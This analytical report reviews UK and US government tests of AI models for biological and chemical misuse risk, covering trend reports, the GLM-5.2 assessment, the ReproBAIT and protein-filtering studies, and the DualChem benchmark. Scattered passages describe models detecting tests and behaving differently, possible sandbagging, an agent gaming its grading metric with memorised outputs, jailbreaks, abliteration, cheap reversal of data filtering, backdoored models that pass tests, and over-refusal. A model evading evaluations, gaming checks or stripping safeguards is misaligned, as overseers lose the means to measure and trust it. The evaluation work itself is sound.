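Human experts then checked a small sample of the feasible answers and lowered the scores of more than 70% of them. If all those scores fell below 5, and o1-preview's answers did no better than the rest, its 86% would fall to less than 26%. That figure is probably too low, because the experts followed the rubric instead of using their own judgement, and some of the answers they marked down might have worked. A common fault was describing the DNA carrier for the new gene only in general terms, when the rubric required a specific name.

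A model that never reaches 5 can't supply a complete plan by itself, although a skilled user could fill the gaps. A model that passes can write a plan, but Pencharz and colleagues considered it unclear whether passing predicts how much the model would help in a laboratory. Writing a plan involves no trial and error, while much of the difficulty of laboratory work comes after the first attempt fails. They also had no human baseline, so they didn't know how often an expert would have scored 5.

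### The Frontier AI Trends Report

On 18 December 2025, UK AISI published its Frontier AI Trends Report, which covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025. The report gives many figures for the question sets but hardly any for the studies with people, although the UK government had promised "hard numbers" in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

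| Test | Material | Human comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | More than 280 open questions | Experts scored 38% | Best models up to 60% better than experts |
| Chemistry questions | More than 280 open questions | Experts scored 48% | Behind biology, but catching up |
| Troubleshooting questions | Part of both sets above | Experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry | Best models almost 90% better than experts |
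| Troubleshooting from images | Three tasks | Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% | Models first beat experts in mid-2025 |
| Writing protocols | Three tasks shown | Expert score not stated | First feasible protocols in late 2024 |
| Plasmid design by agents | Two versions | Not stated | Agents find the pieces but struggle to finish |
| Non-experts writing protocols | Number of people not stated | Group with only the internet | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |
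| Beginners in a laboratory | Number of people not stated | Not stated | Beginners can succeed at hard tasks with a model |

The percentages by which models beat experts are relative, so they sound larger than the differences in score. Experts scored 38% on the biology questions, so a model that does 60% better scores about 61%. In 2022, models did about 40% worse than the experts, scoring about 23%. On biology troubleshooting, the best models in 2025 scored about 83%.

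The experts had PhDs or equivalent experience, and UK AISI gives four years in biosecurity policy as an example of such experience. Someone with that background may know little about failed experiments, so this group is easier to beat than "PhD-level" suggests.

Troubleshooting matters more than general knowledge because a beginner is likely to get stuck when an experiment fails. UK AISI first saw a model outperform experts at troubleshooting in mid-2024. In the joint tests a few months later, however, US AISI found both Claude and o1 weaker than experts at fixing laboratory procedures. The two institutes used different questions and experts, and whether a model is "better than experts" seems to depend a good deal on both. The evidence was clearer by late 2025, when every frontier model that UK AISI tested outperformed experts.

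Beginners may not be able to describe in words what went wrong, so UK AISI added troubleshooting questions with images, such as photos of bacterial colonies in a dish. Until shortly before mid-2025, the models gave far worse advice than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory could.

UK AISI graded protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, on the 10-point scale from the long-form tasks. It also tested some of the protocols in a laboratory and found them workable. This partly reduces the doubts about the automated grader, but the report doesn't give the number of protocols tested or identify who tested them. If trained scientists did, they could have made up for gaps that would stop a beginner.

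Plasmids are small rings of DNA that biologists use for tasks such as genetic engineering. UK AISI gave AI agents web search and biology software and asked them to design a plasmid. In the easier version, the agents received database references for the pieces of DNA they needed, while in the harder version they had to work out what to look for. By 2025, the agents could find the right pieces from general instructions, but they struggled to complete a design, making errors such as joining the pieces in the wrong order.

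UK AISI nevertheless estimates that AI might cut this work from weeks to days. Both findings make sense if someone who knows the field checks and finishes the design, so the test is better evidence that AI helps specialists than that it helps beginners.

All these scores could be too low. UK AISI often can't train a model further before testing it, and doesn't always build an agent suited to the task or let the model use as much computing power as it could. Models could also score too low by deliberately underperforming. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts from earlier tests for signs of this and found none, though a few models detected that they were being tested and acted differently. On the other hand, a model that does well in a controlled test may be less useful to someone working in a real laboratory with limited money and time.

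### Studies with beginners

In one UK AISI study, non-experts wrote protocols for viral recovery. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The 4.7 figure compares odds, which are successes divided by failures, so it doesn't mean that people with a model were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20 out of 100 people succeeded with only the internet, their odds would be 20/80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, or 54 successes out of 100, a gain of 34 percentage points. But if only 2 out of 100 succeeded with the internet, about 9 out of 100 would succeed with a model, a gain of 7 points. UK AISI doesn't report the success rates, so readers can't calculate the actual gain.

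UK AISI's internal laboratory studies get closer to the real concern. It reports that beginners could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and that those who used it more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. The model's advice may have helped, but determined people may also both ask more questions and work more carefully, and someone whose experiment has already failed has less reason to keep asking.

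The finding weakens the idea that a lack of hands-on skill will always stop people who have only an AI model to advise them. It doesn't measure uplift, because UK AISI gives no success rate for beginners without a model. A larger trial, described in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, found no statistically significant advantage from AI on the full set of core tasks. That is compatible with the result on writing protocols, since a better plan doesn't improve the hands-on skill needed to carry it out. UK AISI said in the Trends Report that it aimed to release more of its research on how people use models in laboratories.

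### Biological safeguards over time

In tests with biological requests, UK AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading model and more than 7 hours to jailbreak another released six months later, a 40-fold increase. UK AISI expects that a beginner would need far longer to jailbreak the second model. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, although UK AISI also observed that several companies added further layers of protection in that period.

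The improvement was uneven. The safeguards on some recent models were still easy to bypass, and protection was often weaker outside biology. Open-weight models were the hardest to defend, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. In data from a public competition, general capability explained less than a tenth of the variation in models' resistance. UK AISI thinks the main factor is how much effort a company puts into its defenses.

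Hours of expert work may also become a worse measure of protection if software can do most of the searching for ways past the safeguards. In February 2026, UK AISI announced on its blog an automated technique that defeats the best-defended systems. An attacker who gets past the safeguards may still receive an answer that is wrong or too difficult for a beginner to use.

### The MI5 warning and the findings reported with it

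On 13 October 2026, MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, warned that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026). He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre (Khanna, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, 2026). The centre is based at MI5 and draws on UK AISI and other agencies. McCallum said the outcome he feared had not yet happened (EconoTimes, *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*, 2026).

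EconoTimes reported the warning together with two UK AISI findings: models had outperformed experts on biology questions, but they still struggled to design plasmids. Both findings came from the Trends Report and were ten months old. They described models released by October 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models available when McCallum spoke.

UK AISI published two papers on biology 13 days after the speech. Its only 2026 blog posts devoted to chemistry or biology were about these papers. That year it also posted cyber results for several named models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3. Both October papers are about specialized biological tools, and neither updates the tests in the Trends Report.

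### Can coding agents rebuild biological tools?

Some developers describe a biological tool in a paper but keep its code private, either to sell the tool or to control who uses it. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at UK AISI and SecureBio, tests whether a general-purpose coding agent can get around this by building its own version.

The study covered three tools: ProteinMPNN, which proposes a protein sequence that should fold into a given shape; RFdiffusion3, which generates the shapes; and a private tool for designing small molecules. Each agent had 12 hours on one graphics chip, with the training data but no internet access. Agents received the full paper in half of the 72 attempts and only the abstract in the other half.

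The researchers scored each copy on one main measure, as a percentage of the original tool's score. These are the averages for agents that had the full paper, together with the average cost of an attempt:

| Agent | Private molecule tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6% (invalid) |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0% |
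| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |
| Cost per attempt | $12.73 | $19.22 | $31.24 |

Muthupandiyan and colleagues attribute scores above 100% to agents concentrating on the one measure used for grading, so these scores don't mean that an agent built a better tool. For the molecule tool, that measure was whether the designs were chemically valid, which is a low bar because a valid molecule can still be useless.

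GPT-5.6 Sol's score on RFdiffusion3, which suggested a near-perfect copy, is invalid because the agent had stored known protein structures and returned those instead of generating new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached 60% in its best attempt with the paper, but almost all of its proteins lacked a structural element that 98 of the original tool's 100 proteins had. The researchers concluded that no agent had clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3.

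That failure is only limited reassurance, because the time limit may have been the main obstacle, and someone with a bigger budget wouldn't face it. The researchers also ran the original RFdiffusion3 training code, without adjusting it, for 12 hours on the same kind of chip, and it scored 0%.

Agents did almost as well with less published detail. On ProteinMPNN, they averaged 92.2% with the full paper and 84.5% with only the abstract. But they may have drawn on training data about ProteinMPNN. An automated check found signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts, compared with only 3 of 24 for the private tool. The private tool's results are therefore better evidence that an agent can work from a description, even though its test was easier.

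Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that keeping code private doesn't ensure control over what a tool can do. The experiment supports this for simple functions, but the agents received the training data ready-made. Someone copying a tool built on private data would have to find a substitute for that data, and the researchers suggest that controls on data deserve more study.

### A direct test of specialized models

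Whether UK AISI has tested a specialized biological model depends on what counts as a test. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of protein models that the team trained to test a safeguard. Seven of the paper's 12 authors are UK AISI researchers.

The safeguard is leaving viral proteins out of the training data. Responses to the 2024 US request for information had offered mixed evidence on whether this works.

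Maiwald and colleagues used an existing design, ESM-2, to train models on data with and without viral proteins, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They tested the models' predictions about mutations against ProteinGym, which has 31 sets of measurements for viral proteins and 186 for other proteins.

The filter was selective. As the unfiltered models grew from the smallest size to the largest, their predictions improved for both kinds of protein. The filtered models achieved 99% of that improvement for nonviral proteins but only 36% for viral ones, though the viral figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). A single family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, so a developer couldn't assume that the filter protects equally well against every virus it covers.

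The researchers could also reverse the effect of the filtering. When they trained the filtered models further on the excluded data, the models regained almost all of the lost performance. This took less than $80 of computing even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models, but many useful biological models are small.

An earlier study of data filtering in general-purpose models, by the University of Oxford, UK AISI and the research group EleutherAI, had seemed more promising. When Oxford announced it, co-author Stephen Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Filtering resists tampering much better than safeguards added after training, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing this filter would also cost less than $100 if the attacker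 already had suitable data.

The protein study measures how well models predict the properties of viral proteins, not how much the models could help someone cause harm. The researchers note that no benchmark yet connects the two for this type of model. UK AISI does not appear to have published a risk assessment of a specialized biological model that another developer had released or was about to release.

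### What UK AISI withholds

UK AISI doesn't disclose the details of its high-risk tasks, "to prevent misuse". The Trends Report also omits model and company names because UK AISI wanted to show general trends, not compare products. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models, their filtered and excluded data, and the code for the further training because a finding about how to undo a safeguard could be dangerous. Muthupandiyan and colleagues left the private molecule tool unnamed for commercial reasons.

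Preventing misuse is a good reason to keep tasks and models private, but it doesn't explain why the studies with beginners were published without the number of participants or their success rates. An attacker would gain nothing from learning how many people took part. UK AISI also checks models against the companies' own risk thresholds, but the Trends Report gives none of those results, so the public can't tell whether any model UK AISI tested had crossed its developer's threshold.

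## US testing since 2025: agreements with developers and the GLM-5.2 assessment

Since June 2025, the US center has completed many more tests than it has published. Its mandate still covers biological and chemical weapons, and five large developers have agreed to let it examine their models before release. The clearest public example of its biological testing since then is a small part of a July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model from a Chinese company.

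### The mandate since June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new mandate on 3 June 2025, when US AISI became CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed under the guise of national security and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. But he kept biosecurity, chemical weapons and cybersecurity on the list of "demonstrable risks" for CAISI to focus on.

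The statement doesn't define "demonstrable", and hacking risks are easier to demonstrate than biological ones. Testers can build a computer network and let a model attack it. Nobody can responsibly demonstrate a biological weapon, so CAISI would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as exam questions or laboratory work with harmless materials.

Lutnick told CAISI to develop its tests with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies, which know more than NIST about weapons and who might seek them. He also told it to look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behavior in foreign models.

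Nothing in the statement prevents CAISI from testing specialized biological models, many of which come from universities. The statement describes CAISI as industry's contact point for "commercial AI systems", but its instruction to evaluate national security risks covers "AI capabilities" in general.

### The biosecurity tasks in the AI Action Plan

Seven weeks later, the White House published its national AI strategy, the U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Its biosecurity section recommends three actions, none with a deadline:

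- Require institutions with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and enforce this instead of trusting institutions to certify it themselves.
- Find a way for DNA suppliers to share data, so that they can spot customers who may be fraudulent or malicious.
- Build and update "national security-related AI evaluations", through CAISI, national security agencies and research institutions.

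The first two actions are about DNA suppliers, and the White House's November 2026 policy on synthetic DNA carries out much of the first. Only the third concerns AI models, and it contains nothing specific to biology because it repeats, word for word, an action from the plan's section on frontier models. That section also calls for CAISI to lead evaluations of frontier models with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

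American models are worth testing first because, according to the plan, the United States leads in AI, so the risks in its best models are "likely to be a preview" of what its adversaries will have later. The plan also asked CAISI to study the adversaries' models directly, assessing their capabilities, how widely people use them and whether they repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.

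In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, Melissa Hopkins welcomed the biosecurity tasks on behalf of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, but wanted CAISI to be selective. Hopkins suggested that it first choose the outcomes it most wanted to prevent, with pandemics at the top, then identify the capabilities that could lead to them, and then design tests. Hopkins warned that running dozens of expensive tests for every kind of biological risk would be hard to sustain and could draw attention to less serious dangers. This advice seems right for a center with $10 million a year, although the plan doesn't rank biological risks.

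Hopkins also wanted CAISI to offer voluntary tests to the developers of a very small number of specialized biological models, such as Evo 2. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly recommends that CAISI test the most advanced biological design tools, including noncommercial ones. The Action Plan mentions "biological foundation models", but in a proposal to sequence the genomes of life on federal land. The sequences could provide more data to train such models. Hopkins suggested that the program exclude pathogens that could cause epidemics, or restrict access to their data.

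The plan also encourages American companies to publish open-weight models. It lets each developer decide whether to do so, even if CAISI has found that the model has a dangerous biological capability.

### The agreements with developers

CAISI renegotiated US AISI's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

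NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the testing process. A developer gives CAISI a model before public release, frequently with its safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI tests the model, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part. These evaluators also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes and which brings together national security experts from several agencies. CAISI can test the model again after release. The results may lead the developer to make "voluntary product improvements".

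In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI compared the Chinese model with several American ones. For the capability tests, it used versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards, such as filters, switched off. The models kept the refusals they had learned in training.

That difference could matter a great deal in biology, because those refusals can still hide a model's knowledge. NIST's announcement refers to models with "reduced or removed" safeguards, so CAISI may have had less restricted versions for its unpublished tests.

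The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Lutnick had put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations only, so another agency may lead the classified ones, but NIST doesn't explain how the work is divided. Results from classified tests would be even harder to publish.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST gives no breakdown by subject, and its announcement doesn't mention biology, so outsiders can't tell how many of these models CAISI ran biological tests on. The latest pre-release biological results in NIST's list of CAISI publications are those for o1, from December 2024. The agreements give the government information about the models, but the announcement mentions no requirement to share it with anyone else.

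### What CAISI tested in GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, and NIST released it on 17 July. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

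The assessment has sections on general capabilities, hacking, agent security and safeguards. Biology has no section of its own. Its main appearance is in the safeguards section, where CAISI gave several models a private set of "select sensitive biological queries", each with and without a jailbreak that anyone could find online. It then calculated two scores:

- Compliance is the share of responses that fully comply with the request. Other language models did the grading.
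- Detail is the percentage of keywords relevant to the request that a response contains. Each query has its own rubric.

The first score would count a jailbroken model's answer as compliance even if it were too vague to use. The second score corrects for this, because such an answer would score low on detail.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological queries less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. Public jailbreaks often made its responses less detailed, so CAISI called it "moderately robust" to them.

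The biology point in CAISI's (2026) summary of the assessment compares GLM-5.2 only with American models. It omits the finding that GLM-5.2 refused more of these queries than its Chinese competitors.

CAISI describes the biology results in charts and words but doesn't give the number of requests it tested. Its equivalent set for hacking has 30 requests. If the biology set were the same size, a model that answered half of them would have a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 18 percentage points. The gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models is probably too large to be explained by this error, since CAISI describes it as "much higher", but the order of the Chinese models might be due to chance.

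### Why the test measures willingness

CAISI says its biology set "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy". A model can therefore score well with detailed answers that are wrong.

A harmless example is a question about how to sterilize jars for jam. The rubric might list four keywords, "boil", "jar", "lid" and "minutes". A model that recommends boiling the jars and lids for ten minutes would score 100% for detail. A model that recommends boiling the jars and lids for ten seconds, and adds that this saves several minutes, would get the same score, even though jam stored in those jars may go moldy.

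Suppose two models each get 100 sensitive queries. The first answers 60, 15 of them correctly. The second answers 20, all correctly. CAISI's test doesn't measure accuracy, so the first model would score three times as high on willingness to help, even though the second gives more correct answers.

CAISI doesn't explain why it left out accuracy. One likely reason is that checking the answers would take experts and an answer key, which would itself contain dangerous information. Compliance takes much less work to grade and is still useful to measure, because a refusal protects people whether or not the model could have answered correctly.

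The test also doesn't measure how much legitimate biology work the safeguards block. For hacking, CAISI wrote requests with a clearly malicious purpose, because many hacking tasks also have legitimate uses. It describes the biological queries only as "sensitive", and a vaccine researcher might have good reasons to ask a sensitive question. A model that refused every question about biology would get the best possible result, so the test should ideally include ordinary biology questions as well.

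### How biology compares with hacking in the same assessment

CAISI examined hacking much more thoroughly than biology:

| | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Two benchmarks of difficult hacking tasks | Only general science benchmarks that include some biology |
| Willingness to answer | 30 requests with a stated malicious purpose | Private sensitive queries, number not given |
| Willingness to do long tasks | 10 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws | Not tested |
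| Main result | Refused most malicious requests but none of the long tasks | Answered more often than American models and less often than other Chinese ones |

The hacking results give reason for caution in interpreting the biological ones. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused when CAISI assigned it to exploit software flaws without stating a malicious purpose. An AI agent doing biological work might also refuse a suspicious question but help with the same work when it is presented as a routine project, though CAISI published no test of this.

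The closest evidence on capability comes from general science tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, compared with 90.9% for Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. On FrontierScience, which CAISI ran with science olympiad problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Opus 4.8 79.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

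The gap in hacking was much wider. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, one of the two hacking benchmarks, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. The hacking gap is therefore a poor basis for estimating how far GLM-5.2 is behind in biology. The science scores don't show that the model is dangerous, since answering olympiad problems is very different from making a weapon, but they make it less likely that its answers to the sensitive queries were mostly nonsense.

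The nonprofit SaferAI reached a harsher conclusion about GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused none of SaferAI's hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI also put the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on such tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark.

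This may be consistent with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused some biological queries, since dual-use tasks also have legitimate purposes and a model may be less likely to refuse them. The difference suggests that refusal rates depend heavily on what testers ask, and that CAISI's result shouldn't be generalized to GLM-5.2's behavior across biology.

### Why the results are a lower bound

CAISI tried to get past GLM-5.2's safeguards only by changing the wording of its requests. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can use other methods, such as altering its weights so that it stops refusing ("abliteration"). CAISI therefore describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

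Suppose an open-weight model answers 40 of 100 sensitive queries when asked directly and 45 with the best public jailbreak. A determined user could then get at least 45 answers, and might get nearly all 100 by removing the model's refusals. Nobody knows how many of those answers would be any good.

The figures for American models are also minimums in a sense, because CAISI tried only public jailbreaks on them. UK AISI's experts have jailbroken well-protected models with hours of work. But users of a closed model can't alter its weights, and its developer can block a jailbreak after discovering it. Once people run GLM-5.2 on their own computers, Z.ai can't stop them from altering its weights or block the jailbreaks they use. The real difference between the American and Chinese models may therefore be larger than CAISI measured.

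CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with filters on. It downloaded the Chinese models, including GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, and ran them on its own servers with no added filters. It didn't test the services that the Chinese companies host themselves, which might refuse more requests.

This comparison is fair for a user who can choose between an American company's service and a downloaded Chinese model, but it is a poor measure of how well the companies trained their models to refuse, because part of the American models' advantage may come from their filters. CAISI could have separated the effects of training and filters by also running the biological queries on the unfiltered versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that it already had for its capability tests.

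The ranking among the Chinese models could help a company choose an open-weight model for a public chatbot, and the company might reasonably prefer GLM-5.2 because it refuses more. The ranking hardly matters to a government worried about a determined attacker, who can remove the refusals from any of these models. Knowing which model gives the most accurate help would be more useful to that government, but CAISI's biological test does not measure this.

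### What the other assessments published on biology

CAISI had assessed several Chinese models before GLM-5.2. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the first of these assessments, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CAISI then evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and, the following spring, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Models | Published | Main subjects | What was published on biology |
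|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | Performance, cost, security, censorship and adoption | No separate result among NIST's key findings |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | Hacking, software, science, mathematics, censorship and adoption | Only as part of general science: 83.8% on GPQA |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Capability and cost | Only as part of general science: 90% on GPQA Diamond and 74% on FrontierScience |
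| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | Capability, hacking, agent security and safeguards | Compliance and detail on sensitive queries, plus general science scores |

In the DeepSeek evaluation, the company's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST's summary doesn't break these requests down by subject, so the figure can't be used as a biological result or compared directly with the one for GLM-5.2.

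CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking measured how often the model agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in four languages, but it included no safeguards test and didn't report whether the model would answer a dangerous question about biology. This follows the Action Plan, which called for research on censorship and, where appropriate, published evaluations. The plan also called for biological evaluations, but not for their publication.

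The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro also left out safeguards. CAISI partly filled this gap in July, when it used DeepSeek V4 as a comparison model in its evaluation of GLM-5.2. Readers therefore have to look in the GLM-5.2 report to find out how DeepSeek V4 handles sensitive biological queries.

The V4 evaluation is a good argument for government tests with private questions. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American ones released about two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, some of which weren't public, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't choose the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. Keeping biological queries private also keeps sensitive material out of circulation, but it prevents outside scientists from checking whether the queries are any good.

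Some of these assessments also serve a competitive purpose. When NIST released the DeepSeek evaluation, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". This purpose may help explain why CAISI reported costs and download numbers more fully than biological risk, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

None of the four assessments reports a search for hidden backdoors, although Lutnick had assigned CAISI that task. Backdoors could matter for biology because, as Hopkins described, a state could build a model that behaves well in government tests but follows harmful instructions after release. A short set of queries would probably not detect such a model.

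The center has continued to assess Chinese models. It and UK AISI examined Kimi K3's hacking abilities in July 2026, and it has also published on GLM-5.3, a model Z.ai released on 14 August.

### The June 2026 order and its testing framework

The voluntary testing framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026 covers only hacking. A White House official said the government had completed it by the August deadline and was discussing next steps, Stanciuc reported.

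The government finished the framework a few weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, which may help explain its narrow scope. There has been no comparable public incident in biology to put pressure on the government to act.

No biological counterpart appears to have followed. NIST's list of the center's publications, which runs to December 2026, contains no framework for biological testing. It includes a draft on measuring uplift, but the draft covers how to run studies, not which models developers should submit or when. A classified counterpart could exist without appearing on the list.

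The center can still test models on biology before release under its agreements with the five developers. A framework could add a common rule for choosing which models to test and a fixed testing period, and it could cover developers without agreements. The government would need a capability test it trusts before it could choose models by their biological abilities. It couldn't use the biological test in the GLM-5.2 assessment for this purpose, because a model that knows nothing about biology could still answer every question.

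## DualChem, a chemistry benchmark built with the US government

DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions for testing general-purpose models. Scale AI, a San Francisco company that mainly supplies training data to AI developers, announced it on 28 October 2026. It is the first benchmark from a research agreement that Scale signed with US AISI in February 2025. DualChem tests whether a model's answers are correct, unlike the private biological queries that CAISI put to GLM-5.2.

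### How Scale built it

Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and PhD-level reviewers checked them before Scale added them to the set. The US center and other government experts advised on the scope and categories. According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), the questions cover areas of laboratory chemistry including molecular design, synthesis, purification and validation.

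Each question's purpose is ambiguous. A graduate student might ask it to rescue an experiment, and someone else might use the same words for a harmful reason. Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, argues that existing safety benchmarks often focus instead on openly harmful requests. *SciHazard* (2026), a competing benchmark, similarly describes earlier science tests as mostly factual questions or queries written from templates, some of them based on regulated substances or jailbreaks.

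Scale keeps the DualChem questions private. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, explained in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn to do well on those particular questions. But the questions are hard to keep secret once testing begins, because testers normally have to send them to the developer's servers if the model is closed. CAISI has a separate agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined to research ways of running evaluations while keeping the model or the benchmark confidential.

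Secrecy also makes the benchmark harder to judge. Ho and Berg value benchmarks partly because benchmarks usually come with example questions that outsiders can analyze. Sehwag gave FedScoop only one example, a loose one about how to synthesize a protein, and explained that the same process could produce a good material or a bad one.

### How one harmless question might score

Scale looked at whether a model answers correctly, how risky and beneficial it rates the question, and whether it answers or refuses. Sehwag's announcement doesn't include the scoring rules, so the scales in this example are invented.

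A student makes aspirin in a school laboratory and finds that it melts at a lower temperature than it should. The student asks what went wrong and how to fix it. The experts answer that the aspirin is impure and that the student should dissolve it in a warm solvent, let it crystallize again as it cools, and dry the crystals. They rate the severity of possible misuse at 1 out of 5 and the benefit at 4 out of 5.

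| Model | Advice | Accuracy | Severity rating | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Crystallize it again | Correct | 1 | Answers |
| B | Crystallize it again | Correct | 4 | Answers |
| C | None | No credit | 4 | Refuses |
| D | Store it somewhere colder | Wrong | 1 | Answers |

Model B badly overrates the danger but still gives the student the right help. Model C acts consistently with its own rating and is useless to the student. If testers only checked whether a model refuses questions it considers dangerous, C would look better than B. Model D gives the same risk rating as the experts but doesn't know how to purify aspirin.

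How testers count refusals could also change the accuracy scores. Suppose a model refuses 120 of the 600 questions and answers 300 of the other 480 correctly. It scores 50% if refusals count as wrong answers and 62.5% if testers exclude them. The lower score is a fair measure of how much help a user gets, while the higher one is closer to a measure of the model's knowledge of chemistry.

### What the models did

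Scale tested more than 30 models. They answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the 95% margin of error on one model's score is about 4 percentage points, so the best models were clearly better than the average one. The announcement gives no score for experienced chemists, so it is hard to tell how good 67% is.

The models often identified a possible harmful use of a question but usually answered it anyway. Sehwag told FedScoop that this was the most surprising result. Scale had expected models to refuse more often when they identified high risk and low benefit, and to answer more often when they identified the opposite, but found no such pattern.

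A model may be right to answer a question it has flagged, because Scale chose questions that legitimate chemists ask. Refusing every flagged question would deny help to many students and researchers. The lack of a link between ratings and refusals is more worrying, since it suggests that models refuse for reasons unrelated to their own risk ratings.

But models that rarely refuse anything would also tend to show a weak link. Suppose a model rates 300 of the 600 questions as high-risk and refuses only 12, all of them from those 300. Every refusal fits its ratings, yet it answers 96% of the questions it considers high-risk, and the correlation between rating and refusal is only 0.14. To interpret Scale's finding, readers would need to know how often each model refused.

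A different design could separate these explanations. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 biology prompts in 47 groups. The prompts in each group share the same framing but differ in risk, so if a model refuses the riskiest one and answers the harmless one, the level of risk is probably the reason. An earlier national security benchmark from Scale AI reported two scores, one for harmful answers and one for refusing harmless requests. The DualChem announcement doesn't include a score of the second kind, so it doesn't show how often the models refuse legitimate chemistry requests.

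Scale also compared the models' severity ratings with those of experts and found only weak agreement. Sehwag concludes that models notice sensitive-sounding topics but can't work out what makes a question dual-use. That may well be right, but experts also disagree with each other on ambiguous questions, and no model could closely match the ratings of experts who disagreed. The announcement doesn't report how closely the experts agreed.

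### What DualChem can say about uplift

Scale also tested people, and participants with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use chemistry tasks without a language model and about 48% with one. The 16-point gain is large, but the announcement leaves out the number of participants, the model they used, and whether those without it could search the internet. FedScoop describes uplift as help beyond a person's "existing knowledge base", which is an easier standard to meet than help beyond the tools the person already has.

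The participants also had chemistry degrees, so they knew the vocabulary and could spot some bad answers, although Sehwag spoke of uplift to "a novice". NIST's draft guidance on misuse risk treats people with scientific training as a separate threat from lone actors with little expertise. A beginner might gain less than 16 points because they can't tell good advice from bad, or more because they start from a lower score.

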